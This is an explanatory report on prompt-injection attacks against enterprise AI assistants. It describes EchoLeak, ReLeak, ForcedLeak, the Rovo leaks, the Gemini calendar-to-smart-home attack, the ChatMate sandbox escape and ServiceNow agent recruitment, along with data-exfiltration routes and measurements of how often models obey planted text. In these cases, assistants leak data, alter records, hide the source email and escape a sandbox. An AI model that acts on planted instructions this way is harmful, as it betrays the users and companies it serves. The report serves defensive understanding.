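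A form field for comments accepts any text, including instructions to a model. The agent that later processes the entry receives those instructions along with the customer's name and telephone number. A builder might still consider a form safer than an inbox because it has fixed fields and the company decides what to ask.

Microsoft gave ShareLeak the number CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces the main ratings, including a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, without an account or any action by a user. The possible damage to confidentiality is rated high, and the damage to the accuracy of data is rated "none." That last rating applies to the flaw as reported and may not hold for an agent that can also edit records. The entry lists an official fix and no known exploitation.

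Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, which relays a report by VentureBeat. Claw Times also claims that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration."

The evidence that ShareLeak still worked after Microsoft's patch is poor. It is second-hand, and Claw Times calls the patch four months old when by its own dates it was three. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says only that such vulnerabilities are hard to mitigate fully despite both companies' patches. This is true of prompt injection in general and does not mean that ShareLeak still worked, though someone may have turned it into a claim about this patch. The "official fix" label shows that Microsoft released a fix but doesn't show that anyone outside the company tested it. Still, without a published attack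 on the patched version, there is no good reason to believe that the patch failed.

Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described," according to Claw Times. That statement covers only the reported scenario, but Salesforce also turned on human confirmation by default for actions that agents take by email. This could stop other attacks that send data out by email, if the person asked to confirm notices something wrong.

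Agentforce had leaked data through a lead form before. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on ForcedLeak, an attack found by the security company Noma. The attacker planted an instruction in the form's description field, where it did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about the lead. Agentforce answered the question and also followed the instruction. It looked up information about leads in the customer database and sent it out in the address of an image, as Salesforce Ben explains. Salesforce patched ForcedLeak, but PipeLeak used the lead form again seven months later.

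### EchoLeak

Aim Security found that a single email could be used to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant that Microsoft maintains and sells to companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Aim reported the flaw, EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that starts with an email to an employee, who does not have to open it. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for material relevant to each question. The researchers covered many workplace subjects in one long email so that it would turn up in many searches. When the employee asked about one of those subjects, Copilot retrieved the email, and the model followed the instruction in it, putting the most sensitive information from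 its context into the address of an image.

Microsoft had tried to prevent this by having Copilot remove outside links and images from its answers and by letting the browser load images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers got past the first restriction, then found that one approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server. The planted instruction also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would not have found it among the sources.

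The attack could expose anything in the model's context, such as earlier messages in the conversation and the documents Copilot had retrieved for the question, but not the company's whole archive at once. Ravia believes no setting or amount of care by users could have prevented it. He reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a scholarly case study, calls the attack of the same name the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Whether it was the first depends on how one counts, since Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in "a dozen different products." Unlike those attacks, Aim's did not require the employee to click a link or point Copilot to the attacker's text.

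### ReLeak, eighteen months later

The same research team, now at Cato, published three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents this time to write and test the planted instructions.

Each leak began with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request. They differed in how the data got out:

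- **Images.** Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the address and so passed the information to the attacker's server.
- **Generated files.** Copilot created a file containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's software later requested that address while processing the file in the background. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The request could come after the conversation had ended, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out, so closing the chat would not have helped.
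- **Code.** Copilot can run programs in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from everything else. Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers' code sent data straight to an outside server.

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft patched the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. Copilot users were therefore exposed to the code flaw for at least four weeks after it was reported, and to the other two for about three months or more. Only the code flaw has a public entry in the vulnerability catalogue, with a severity score of 8.6. The other two have reserved numbers but no published details, which makes Cato's account of them hard to check.

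| | EchoLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | December 2026 |
| Way in | An email | An email |
| What the employee does | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Asks Copilot an ordinary question |
| Ways out | An image address, through Teams | An image address, through Bing; a generated file; code |
| Fixed before publication | Yes | Yes |
| Known victims | None, according to Microsoft | None known to Cato |

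In both attacks, Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email that Microsoft's classifiers had missed. Both also used images to get data out. Microsoft trusted its own services to fetch images, and for the second attack the researchers found another of these services, Bing, that would pass data on to an outside address. Between the two publications, the security company Varonis had already used Bing this way in SearchLeak, a one-click attack on Copilot's search, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports.

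Cato, which sells AI security products, concludes that Microsoft has made "too little progress." The repeated image leak supports this criticism, but the number of exits is weaker evidence. The researchers had help from AI agents in 2026, and a more thorough search can find more flaws even in a product that has become safer. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Punto Informatico reports how often the attacks succeeded. Cato says an attacker could combine all three exits, but it did not demonstrate them in a single attack.

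### What this means for employee-built assistants

Microsoft's Copilot is an unusually rich target because it can search an employee's mail, files and chats, so its leak does not show that an employee's own assistant must leak too. An assistant connected to one spreadsheet can leak only that spreadsheet and whatever else is in its context. An automation that only writes three values to a table has no chat window in which a browser could load an image.

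The tools given to employee-built assistants also make leaks easier. Zenity Labs argued in 2025 that attackers no longer need image tricks, because agents now come with tools for collecting and sending data. The EchoLeak researchers had to find a Microsoft service that would pass on their data, but the builder of the customer-service replica had already given the agent an email tool.

The two kinds of exit also need different fixes. Microsoft can close an unintended exit, such as Bing passing on data, for every customer at once, because no company relies on it to do business. It cannot remove an email tool that a builder added so that her agent could answer customers, and she remains responsible for that exit. A proper answer and a leak may both be emails containing customer data, and the platform has no simple way to tell them apart.

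She may have both kinds. If the supplier-inbox assistant posts its summaries in a chat program that loads images from outside addresses, those images could carry data out even after she removes the email tool.

### A search feature that was switched off

In August 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that turning off a feature may not stop data from leaking by the route that feature provided. It tested Rovo, the assistant from Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the document-sharing tool Confluence. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organization, and might well do so if they are worried about leaks.

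In the test, a user uploads a guide to organizing work that she found online and asks Rovo to put her Jira tickets in order. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the guide. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, but it also adds the text it finds to an address on the attacker's website and opens that address. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the website's records. If the user comes back to the chat later, she sees sensible suggestions for her tickets and no trace of the leak.

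The attack on Atlassian's Rovo worked even with web search turned off. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* explains that the setting disables searching but does not remove the separate tool for opening web pages. Nothing checks whether an address came from a search result, so an attacker can get Rovo to open an address that it composed itself.

The Hacker News (2026) disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the user has to give Rovo the malicious file and then ask for something. PromptArmor's claim that nobody has to approve sending the data is stronger. PromptArmor also says that an outsider could put the instruction in a support ticket, so the user would not have to upload anything, but its published example uses a file.

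PromptArmor reported the web-search problem on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, and published on 5 August after hearing nothing more. When The Hacker News examined the finding on 8 August, nobody else had confirmed it. It is unclear whether Atlassian has fixed the problem since then.

Atlassian did fix a different leak from Rovo. Varonis found that a link could open Rovo with an attacker's prompt already filled in, so the attack needed only one click by a signed-in user. The researchers used this to extract a private key from Confluence. Such a key is a password-like code that gives one program access to another. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July and paid a $6,000 bounty.

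Varonis' *RovoBlast* also shows how much data such an attack might reach. When the researchers asked Rovo what it could read, its list included Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases and uploaded files. A model's description of its own access is not reliable evidence, and its actual access depends on what a company has connected. However, the researchers also tested their attack on data from SharePoint and Outlook, so Rovo could read data from outside Atlassian's own products.

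Permission controls in Atlassian's Rovo would not have prevented PromptArmor's leak, because the user was allowed to read everything Rovo sent out. A post on Atlassian's community forum, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, could therefore make readers too confident. It answers "No" and says that Rovo applies security and permission controls before any text reaches the model.

Administrators can block Rovo for particular products, but if a company runs several Jira products on one site and blocks Rovo in only one, Rovo's chat and search remain available through the others. According to The Hacker News, Atlassian's documentation does not specify whether the web-search setting covers addresses that Rovo composes itself. An administrator could test this by turning the setting off and asking Rovo to open a page on a website whose visitor records she can read. A recorded visit would prove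 that Rovo can still reach outside websites, but the absence of one would not prove that it can't.

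## How do planted instructions trigger actions in connected systems?

If an assistant can edit records or send requests to other software, a planted instruction can make it do so, as well as leak data. For example, Tenable's travel agent cut the price of a trip to $0 using the tool its builder had provided for changing bookings. In most documented cases, the connected service works correctly and carries out a valid request.

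### From text to action

A model cannot open the supplier records itself. Before each run, the platform adds a list of available functions to the context, with a description of each and the values it needs. A function for editing supplier records might need the supplier's name, the field to change and the new content. To make an edit, the model writes the function's name and these values in a fixed format that software can read.

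The platform then checks that the requested function is on the list and that every required value is present and of the right type. If so, it attaches the permission that the builder stored when she connected the service and sends the request to the records system. That system confirms that this account may edit suppliers, makes the change and returns a result. In SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), Joe Hladik, head of research at the security company Rubrik, describes agents as bots that ask a model what to do and then act.

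None of these checks verifies where the new value came from, so a bank account number copied from a stranger's attachment passes them as easily as one the builder typed.

The attack still fails if the model does not write the tool call. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant could reply to emails, but he had told it not to. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the assistant never revealed the secret. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and its instructions forbade revealing that file. After about 500 emails, it also noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, which an assistant in an ordinary office would have no reason to suspect.

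### An unwanted function or an altered value

An attacker can get the model to call a function that the task does not need. For example, the accounts team may want only a summary of each invoice, but a planted instruction makes the assistant edit the supplier's record as well.

The attacker can also have the assistant call its usual function but with one value changed. Suppose the builder lets the supplier-inbox assistant prepare payments for a manager to release. Hartwell Paper has sent an invoice for $1,840.00, so the team expects to pay Hartwell. The planted instruction changes only the account number, replacing Hartwell's account ending in 2096 with the attacker's ending in 7731.

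The platform's log might contain these entries:

| Case | Function | Values | Access rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Prepare payment | Hartwell Paper, $1,840.00, account ending 2096 | Builder's | Success |
| Altered value | Prepare payment | Hartwell Paper, $1,840.00, account ending 7731 | Builder's | Success |
| Unwanted function | Edit supplier | Hartwell Paper, account ending 7731 | Builder's | Success |

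All three log entries show a permitted function, an authorized account and no error, because the log records what the platform carried out and each request was valid.

AppOmni, a company that sells monitoring software for such agents, recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agent used. This would catch the unwanted function if the assistant was only supposed to write a summary. It is less useful if the assistant also handles suppliers' changes of address, because edits are then part of its normal work. The comparison would miss the altered value, since the assistant was supposed to prepare a payment. Someone reading the log would notice that attack only if they knew Hartwell's real account number.

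Criminals have already exploited a legitimate function in this way, though without a planted instruction. Willison (2026) relays reports that attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to other people's Instagram accounts, and that it complied. This is a reasonable function for a support assistant, because people lose access to their old mailboxes. Willison thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked. The damage came from connecting a model to the whole account-recovery process.

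### Customer addresses in Salesforce

In its August 2025 talk, Zenity demonstrated an unauthorized change to customer records through Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the attack had three preconditions:

- The company had a web-to-case form, a public form that turns a customer's message into a case record in Salesforce. Zenity found hundreds of these with Google searches.
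- The company had switched on an action for Einstein from Salesforce's ready-made library.
- A sales employee asked Einstein about cases, for example which ones were open.

The attacker submitted cases containing planted instructions through the form. When the employee asked her question, Einstein read those cases and replaced the email address in every customer contact record with one the attacker had chosen. Mail from the company to its customers would then go to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read it and forward it. Zenity's claim that this reroutes "all customer communication" is slightly overstated, because a customer who starts a new conversation would still reach the company directly.

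Zenity classifies the attack as zero-click. Changing every contact at once would be obvious to anyone who checked the records. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could change just one large customer's address, and the edit would look like any other correction by the sales team.

Salesforce first told Zenity that its engineers knew of the problem and were working on a fix, but gave no date and closed the case. Zenity later listed the problem among flaws that vendors had declined to fix, although the reply it published from Salesforce said a fix was under way. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025, before the talk, and had tested the fix. That statement did not rule out other attacks through public forms, and Noma's ForcedLeak, published that September, used such a form.

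### Calendar invitations and home devices

An assistant connected to several services can read a planted instruction in one and act on it in another. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used Google Calendar invitations to make Gemini open the windows, start the boiler and switch on the lights in an apartment.

The researchers tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker in their scenario knows the victim's email address and has no special training in attacking AI systems. The victim's calendar must accept the invitation, and users can set it to accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email.

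The attack on the home devices worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with a planted instruction in the title, and it appears in the victim's calendar.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini's calendar agent fetches the events and returns their titles, including the planted instruction.
4. The victim thanks Gemini, and Gemini then operates the device.

Google had tried to prevent one agent from starting another. A main model, the *orchestrator*, receives the user's request and assigns tasks to specialized agents for the calendar, email or home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's context is private. But the calendar agent has to report its findings to the orchestrator so that the user gets an answer. The planted instruction reached the orchestrator in that report, and the orchestrator started the home agent when the victim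 next replied.

The calendar agent had no access to the windows, so restricting its tools would not have helped. Few office assistants control windows, but an instruction planted in a calendar could reach a mailbox or a customer database in the same way if one orchestrator has agents for both the calendar and the other system.

The researchers also deleted a calendar event. On Android phones, they made Gemini open a website that revealed the victim's approximate location and start a Zoom call that broadcast video from the victim's camera. The paper's total of 14 attacks includes two that its text presents as possible extensions, a phishing link and a self-spreading email, and a third for which it relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration.

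Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although the ratings they list give ten out of 14, or 71 percent. They rate opening the windows as critical, because someone could then photograph the user at home without consent, and starting the boiler as high. Almost all the attacks are rated "very likely," based on average scores for how easy an attack is to carry out, such as the equipment, expertise and preparation needed. The paper does not report how often the attacks failed, so the rating is not an attack success rate.

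The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google then required the user's confirmation for more sensitive operations, including controlling devices and acting across applications. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out planted instructions. Google says it tested these measures against the original attacks and many variations, but the paper contains no other evidence that they worked. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical," although the researchers had filmed them on working accounts.

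### Running an attacker's code

Some assistants can write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. An attacker who controls the program can attempt actions that the builder did not provide as tools. ReLeak used Copilot's code feature to send data out, and researchers have shown other consequences in two more products.

Salt Labs, a security research team, tested Manus, an AI agent that can work with a user's Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus flagged the first hidden instruction as malicious and alerted the user. The researchers noticed that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction and had stopped only because a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous. They then sent a disguised version, and Manus ran the code in the email on a server and issued a warning only afterward.

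A late warning is still useful if the assistant has only written a false summary, because the user can ignore the summary, but it cannot undo what a program has already done. The test code was harmless, so the experiment shows that a stranger's email could start a program, but not how much damage such a program could have done. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program and says the attack no longer works.

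Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed in an earlier test that a planted instruction could make the Manus agent open part of its own machine to the public internet without asking for confirmation.

Rubrik's ChatMate attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot had more serious results. An employee uploaded a Word document for an ordinary task, and hidden text in it led Copilot to run the attacker's code. Fiehler (2026) explains in *Phantom Keystrokes* that the code escaped from Copilot's sandbox and opened a two-way channel to the attacker. The attacker could then use the employee's access rights to send requests to her live Copilot session and read the replies. *ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) lists emails, calendar events and files among the material exposed.

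Fiehler says there was no malware alert or other obvious sign of the attack, and the assistant would have seemed to be working normally. The attacker could also use the channel to adjust each request based on the previous answer, which someone who plants an instruction usually cannot do.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-32193. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026) reproduces the researcher's announcement, which calls the flaw critical and mentions a $48,000 bounty from Microsoft, six times what Zenity received for its attack on Copilot Studio. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Rubrik presented it at Black Hat in August 2026.

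Hladik claimed in an interview sponsored by Rubrik that the escape gave "basically free access" to files in a customer's SharePoint and OneDrive. Fiehler says the attacker could reach only the data the victim could access, which for many employees would still be a great deal. Prompt injection was only the first step. The escape also depended on flaws in the sandbox and Microsoft's cloud, which Microsoft can repair like other software faults.

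### One agent recruits another

An attacker can also reach a powerful tool through a less powerful assistant, if that assistant's output becomes the input of another assistant that can use the tool. The second assistant then receives the attacker's text from inside the company, so the text looks more trustworthy than an email from a stranger.

Aaron Costello, then at AppOmni, showed in 2025 how a planted instruction could trigger actions in Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow. He created an account that could open tickets but could not read other people's, and put an instruction in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then used an agent that categorizes and summarizes tickets. This agent could not edit anything, so it called a second agent that could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where his account could read them.

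Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the user who started the conversation, in this case the administrator, so the rights of the person who wrote the planted text made no difference. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to send records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow had connected the two agents by default. When a company publishes agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow puts them in one team and makes each available to the others. A builder who reviewed only the summarizing agent would therefore have found nothing dangerous among its tools.

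ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that he found the behaviour alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI." His attack required the second agent to use its tools without supervision, and AppOmni does not report how many attempts failed. The test is good evidence that default settings can connect a harmless agent to a dangerous one, but it gives little indication of how reliably an attacker could exploit this.

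Text can also move between systems without agents recruiting each other. Some companies have a support address where ordinary software, with no language model involved, automatically copies each email into a Jira ticket. Zenity sent a planted instruction to such an address and waited for a programmer to ask Cursor, an AI coding tool, to look through the tickets. Cursor then collected passwords and keys from the programmer's computer and sent them to the attacker.

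Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. That advice is hard to apply here because the programmer was searching the company's own task tracker and had no obvious reason to suspect that an outsider had written one of the tickets.

An attack that passes through two assistants may work even if the second never reads the planted instruction. In tests described in Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, Zenity got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to put a tablet in the shopping cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase, but the researchers then had it ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to do so, and Rufus did. Rufus had received a normal request from a customer's account, so a prompt injection filter would have found nothing in the text.

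Zenity also planted an instruction on a web page that made Atlas message every contact in a user's WhatsApp account, inviting them to sign up through the same page. The message could spread further if recipients gave the link to similar agents, but people who opened it themselves would not pass it on automatically. OpenAI, which received the findings in January 2026, says it has since strengthened Atlas's protections.

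### The supplier inbox with a second automation

The builder of the supplier inbox might guard against such attacks by letting her automation read incoming email and add rows to a shared table, but not reply to suppliers or edit their records. Suppose a colleague then builds a second automation that starts whenever a new row appears and updates the supplier's record to match. He considers the table safe because only the department and its automations can write to it.

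An attacker sends an invoice in Hartwell Paper's name, with a planted instruction to record the account ending in 7731 as Hartwell's new one.

| Step | What happens | Where the account number seems to come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The forged invoice reaches the supplier inbox | An outside email |
| 2 | The first automation adds a row with the new account number | The department's table |
| 3 | The row starts the second automation, which calls the function for editing supplier records | The department's table |
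| 4 | The records system replaces Hartwell's account number | The company's supplier records |
| 5 | Hartwell sends a genuine invoice, and the company pays the account on record | The company's supplier records |

Only the first automation followed a planted instruction. The second ran as its builder intended but used a false number, which a filter for planted instructions would not catch.

The change also defeats software that compares the account number for each payment with the supplier's record. The software would now approve the attacker's account and flag the correct one on Hartwell's next invoice. A clerk might conclude that Hartwell had made a mistake.

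Suppose one employee's automation reads email from strangers but cannot edit supplier records, while a colleague's edits those records but reads only a company table. Each builder could review their own automation and reasonably approve it. But if the first automation writes to the table that the second reads, a stranger could send an email that changes the account the company pays.

The logs are divided the same way. His log shows that a new row arrived and that his automation updated Hartwell's record, as it does for every row. To find the forged invoice, an investigator would have to work out which run of the other automation added the row, then open the email that started that run.

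## How common are these attacks, and how often do they work?

Most of the leaks and unauthorized actions described so far come from researchers' tests, which show what an attacker could do but not how many attackers try or how often they succeed. A company's risk depends on how much planted text its assistants read and how often the model follows it. For example, the supplier-inbox assistant could run for years without harm on an easily fooled model if nobody sent it a planted instruction, but could fail even on a very resistant model if thousands of attackers kept writing to it.

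Researchers have counted instructions planted on the public web, while AI developers measure how often AI systems follow such instructions, using attacks chosen for their strength. The instructions found on the web are much cruder, so multiplying a web count by a developer's success rate would give a meaningless number.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects copies of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers first looked for well-known phrases, such as those addressing an AI reader directly. They then used Gemini to classify each match by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These extra steps were needed because most matches were in articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

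Most of the genuine instructions seemed to come from individuals playing pranks or experimenting. One hidden instruction was for assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to summaries, and others wanted them to recommend the owner's business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

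A smaller number of the injections were malicious. Some told assistants to collect login details and email them to an attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Others told assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, an attack that Google considered unlikely to work. Google saw few of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

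Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be an increase from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The increase is a sign of growing interest, but it is little help in estimating the size of the problem.

Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, for 3,963 phrases. Fewer than half of the matches were real planted instructions. The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387.

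The table shows what the instructions were apparently for. The numbers add up to more than the total because some instructions had several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
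| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attacks aimed at data theft, nine were attempts to extract the assistant's instructions and four were attempts to extract other secrets. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators planted 81 percent of all the instructions, and less than 2 percent came from visitors' comments and posts. The findings therefore mainly reflect a conflict between website owners and companies that collect their text automatically. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, but they were often meant defensively, so hidden text is not proof of an attack.

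An assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would come across a planted instruction about once every three and a half years. Real assistants don't open pages at random, and the instructions were more common on less popular websites. Even among popular sites, they were more common in some categories, such as job listings and shopping. Many of the instructions were also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained one then.

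Both studies found that serious attacks are rare on the web, but they don't independently confirm each other because both started by searching Common Crawl for known phrases. Such a search would miss an instruction worded as an ordinary business request. The archive also leaves out pages that require a login and can miss planted text that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and Acharya call their count a lower bound for these reasons. They report that 99 percent of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, but they searched largely for that kind of instruction, which affects how crude the attacks look.

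The security company Forcepoint searched public websites at about the same time as Google and found attempts at payment fraud. One page contained all the details of a PayPal transaction, with instructions for agents that can make payments. Another tried to steer payments to a donation link. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers both companies' findings, does not mention any agent making a payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought the same templates on several websites suggested organized tools.

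### Do models obey the instructions found on websites?

Khodayari and Acharya's team also tested 100 different planted instructions from those they had found. They asked 13 models to summarize the page containing each instruction. They gave every model each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and checked all the answers by hand.

| Format of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
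|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full response from the web server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models reading plain text. The other groups of models obeyed injected instructions in plain text between 2.4 and 3.4 percent of the time. The paper compares the 8 percent with 0.2 to 1.1 percent for formats that keep the page's structure, but those figures are averages across all models. The equivalent average for plain text is 3.9 percent.

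The researchers think structure helps because it shows the model that an instruction was in a comment or hidden by styling, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. But part of the advantage comes from failures to answer rather than resistance, because HTML code and full server responses can be too long for a model to process, and a model that doesn't answer can't follow an injected instruction. The structured snapshot gives the fairest comparison because it caused few failures, and it still reduced the rate at which models followed injected instructions from 3.9 to 1.1 percent.

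Many platforms extract plain text from the files they process, and the builder of the supplier-inbox assistant probably can't change that. The study did not test email or invoices, but if the same pattern holds for them, her assistant would receive planted instructions as plain text, the format in which models follow them most often.

Closed commercial models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs and explicitly identified it in about a quarter of the 800. In six cases across the whole study, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

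These rates are low, but most of the instructions were crude and many were written to confuse web scrapers, so the rates don't predict how a model would respond to a carefully written attack. The models also had no tools, so the study measured whether planted text changed a summary, not whether it could make an assistant send an email or edit a record.

### Planted instructions in email

For the supplier inbox, the most important question is how many planted instructions arrive by email. No public dataset covers private mailboxes the way Common Crawl covers the web, so outsiders depend on what mail providers and security companies choose to publish.

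On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, which sells email security, published an analysis of a campaign that aimed the same message at a person and an AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample looked like internal mail, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector address, which helped it pass filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

The email contained a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and a person who opened the attachment would be exposed to malware or the theft of login details. The email also contained hidden text that could make an AI assistant's summary describe the message as legitimate or urgent. An employee who had overlooked the email might then open it because her assistant recommended it.

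Another Barracuda example resembles the supplier-inbox attack. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda describes this as a real-world example, but Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report whether an assistant followed the instructions or a company lost money.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Without the number of messages checked and the number that contained planted instructions, readers cannot tell whether it involved a handful of emails or millions. Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" links had the same gap.

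Planted instructions in email could become common before anyone knows how well they work. A criminal who already sends phishing messages can add a hidden paragraph for almost nothing, and if the assistant ignores that paragraph, the message may still deceive a person. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect attacks on AI agents.

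### Confirmed losses

A planted instruction in a real email proves only that someone tried to attack, not that an assistant obeyed or that a company lost anything. Vendors' severity ratings and bounties don't prove a loss either. For example, Microsoft rated Zenity's attack on a Copilot Studio agent critical because of what an attacker could have done, but the agent was a replica with no real customers.

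| Type of evidence | Example | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' test | EchoLeak and ReLeak | Data left Microsoft 365 Copilot in tests, with no known victims |
| Attempt in real material | Barracuda's invoice email | An outsider planted the text, but its effect is unknown |
| Attempt in real material | Commands hidden in résumés | Applicants planted the text, but its effect on hiring is unknown |
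| Harm to real users | Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's support assistant | People lost accounts, but the attackers simply asked the assistant |

The Instagram case therefore hardly counts as prompt injection. At the ICML conference, hidden instructions did affect real reviews, but the organizers had planted those instructions.

Prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims by May 2026, according to Darktrace's *Cómo pueden los ataques de inyección de prompts por correo electrónico dirigirse* (2026). This estimate is more believable because Darktrace sells protection against such attacks and would gain more from reporting a large number. The estimate excludes unconfirmed cases and predates the reports from the summer and autumn of 2026.

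### What developers report about their models

AI developers publish some of their results on prompt injection in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The most useful recent figures come from tests that use attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. The main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds, averaged over the test scenarios.

Anthropic's comparison dates from July 2026 and is quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI published its own comparison in September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

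| Model | Attack success within 15 tries, Anthropic's comparison | Attack success within 15 tries, OpenAI's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Not reported |

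With a single try, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. Both companies show large improvements over their earlier models, but Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent aren't directly comparable because the companies used different versions of the test. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, whereas Anthropic used 1,130 in 28 scenarios, according to a Japanese summary by TechFeed. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in both comparisons, succeeded 27 percent of the time in OpenAI's version and 20 percent in Anthropic's. If Astra's rate were lower than Sol's by the same proportion in Anthropic's version, it would be about 6 percent. This rough estimate suggests that Opus 5 would still be ahead.

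OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so the 8.5 percent figure reflects both the model and some of its protection. Anthropic also has an interest in the result of its comparison. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

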